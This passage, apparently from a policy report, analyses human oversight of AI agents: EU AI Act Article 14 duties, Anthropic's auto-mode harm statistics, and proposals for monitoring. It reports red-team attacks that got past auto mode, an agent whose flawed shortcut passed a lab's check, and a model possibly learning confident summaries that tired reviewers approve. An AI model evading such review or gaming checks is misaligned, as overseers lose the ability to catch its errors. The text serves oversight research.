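Most changes require repeating only part of the test. From 14 August 2026, for example, new Claude Code sessions on several plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another default. Operators who had passed a test of their knowledge of the agent's authority the day before would have needed to retake it, but their time to reach the stop control would not have needed measuring again.

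### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law sets goals for human oversight but provides almost no numbers. Article 14 of the AI Act, as reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system.

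These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, lists employment screening, credit scoring and critical infrastructure among the uses in the stand-alone category. An agent that only sorts email or writes ordinary code will usually fall outside Article 14.

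The only specific number in the article is for biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The article sets no minimum catch rate or maximum response time. A European standard on human oversight is in preparation, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a draft that was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. The draft's abstract, in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for every sector, but no numerical limits. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, adopted an exceptional measure to speed up this work, which allows a draft that does well at the comment stage to skip the formal vote.

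The AI Act's requirement on automation bias is particularly hard to turn into a test. The legal study *Automation bias in the AI Act* notes that providers must enable awareness of the bias, and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes. Awareness may also achieve little, since developers in one survey who knew of incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. A company that wants evidence of effective oversight would do better to measure how many planted faults its staff catch.

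### Does automated review lead to less harm?

Anthropic argues that automated review is safer than the way people typically approve prompts. Its trial with 1,053 testers supports this for obviously dangerous commands. In May and June 2026 it also compared the two in real use, examining sessions that its safety system had flagged from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

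Both percentages describe flagged sessions only. To compare the modes, an evaluator also needs to know how often the safety system flags each one:

share of all sessions with harm = share flagged × share of flagged sessions with harm

Anthropic does not give the shares flagged, so those in this table are invented. The calculation leaves out harm in sessions that nobody flagged.

| Share of sessions flagged | Harmful sessions per 10,000 with manual approval | Harmful sessions per 10,000 in auto mode |
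|---|---|---|
| 1% in both modes | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| 1% with manual approval, 3% in auto mode | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| 3% with manual approval, 1% in auto mode | 18.9 | 2.4 |

Auto mode would do worse than manual mode if the system flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual sessions. That could happen if dangerous attempts trigger a flag even when auto mode blocks them, which would add many harmless sessions to the auto mode group. If the system flags manual sessions more often, auto mode's advantage is larger than it looks.

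Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode did not become the default until August. People working on important production systems may have kept manual approval because a mistake would be serious, which would make manual approval look worse. But auto mode sessions may run longer and include more actions, giving each session more chances to go wrong.

A person didn't necessarily see every action in manual mode either, because users' standing rules still let some actions run without review. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, such as permission to run any Python program. The comparison may therefore be between auto mode and a manual mode with many exceptions to review. That is relevant to Anthropic's choice of default, but less relevant to a company whose staff review every command carefully.

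A gap this large could just about be due to chance if there were 200 flagged sessions in each mode, but almost certainly not if there were 500. Anthropic does not report the number of flagged sessions or how often people agreed with the model's grades. The result is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is weaker evidence than the trial and cannot show how much safer.

A better study would assign the mode at random, check a sample of unflagged sessions and hide the mode from the graders. If serious harm occurred in 6.3 of every 10,000 sessions in one mode and 2.4 in the other, the study would need about 45,000 sessions in each mode to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic could probably collect enough, since it analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions for another study.

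Tests of automated review have also found gaps. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks to get past auto mode; 12% succeeded before Anthropic strengthened the mode and 7% afterwards. Yan cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

### Who has to make oversight possible

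Both sides of this dispute agree that making people approve every action works badly. Anthropic argues that laws should not require such approval, because it would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that people should instead be in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. Its critics reply that most products do not put people in that position.

Passi and Singh say in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people can intervene effectively only if they understand what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. They argue that companies often add a pause button or a confirmation prompt because this is easier than giving a usable account of the agent's work. In one example, five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, about half an hour's reading at 240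 words a minute.

Passi and Singh also observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on its own research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then combine the averages, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly was close to the group average, so the answer passed the laboratory's check. The researchers discovered the mistake only when they looked at how the agent had worked. A model that reviews commands for danger would have found nothing to flag, since every step was harmless.

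Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's point about fading skills to people who supervise AI agents, and add a possible feedback loop. If developers count approval as success when training a model, and tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, the model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

Both papers give developers and employers specific duties. Developers should let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and should make people stop and think before consequential actions. Employers should decide who can halt an agent or withdraw its credentials, give those people enough time and training, and have staff regularly do the work without AI. Passi and Singh warn that otherwise users will take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

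The evidence for the problem these proposals describe is stronger than the evidence that they would fix it. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper that draws largely on research into other kinds of automation, and Passi and Singh's cases come from one laboratory. Neither team tested whether the measures help people catch more of an agent's mistakes. Anthropic also has not shown that people can still intervene well after they stop approving actions, because its interruption rates do not measure how many problems people missed. Researchers could test both positions by planting faults in the agent's finished work to see whether people catch them.

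### What is left for people to do

Automating routine review removes many prompts, but a person still has to decide what the agent may do and settle doubts about whether the user consented to a particular action.

Approving irreversible actions may be manageable. In Anthropic's sample of about a million tool calls by other companies' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a person would get 8 approval requests per 1,000 tool calls, few enough to read properly if each one explains what will happen. The share could be much higher for an agent that sends messages or moves money all day.

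People also have to judge whether the finished work is right, and software can help by showing them what changed. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy so that an automated approver can judge its effects before they become permanent. In tests against six other systems, Caper had the lowest rate of harmful outcomes. It checks the effects of commands against the task, but recognising a flawed scientific method may still take someone who knows the field.

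People also need to check the reviewing model, and random checks are an inefficient way to do it. If 2 in 1,000 actions are dangerous and the model misses 17% of them, a random sample of 100 actions it allowed has only about a 3% chance of including a dangerous one. People would find the model's weaknesses sooner by planting faults for it to catch and concentrating their own checks on payments, deletions and changes to permissions.

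A person has to take over when automated review reaches its limit. Auto mode returns to manual approval after repeated refusals, and by then the agent may have been working alone for hours. The operator will face a difficult case knowing little about what came before it, so evaluators should include this situation in the takeover tests.
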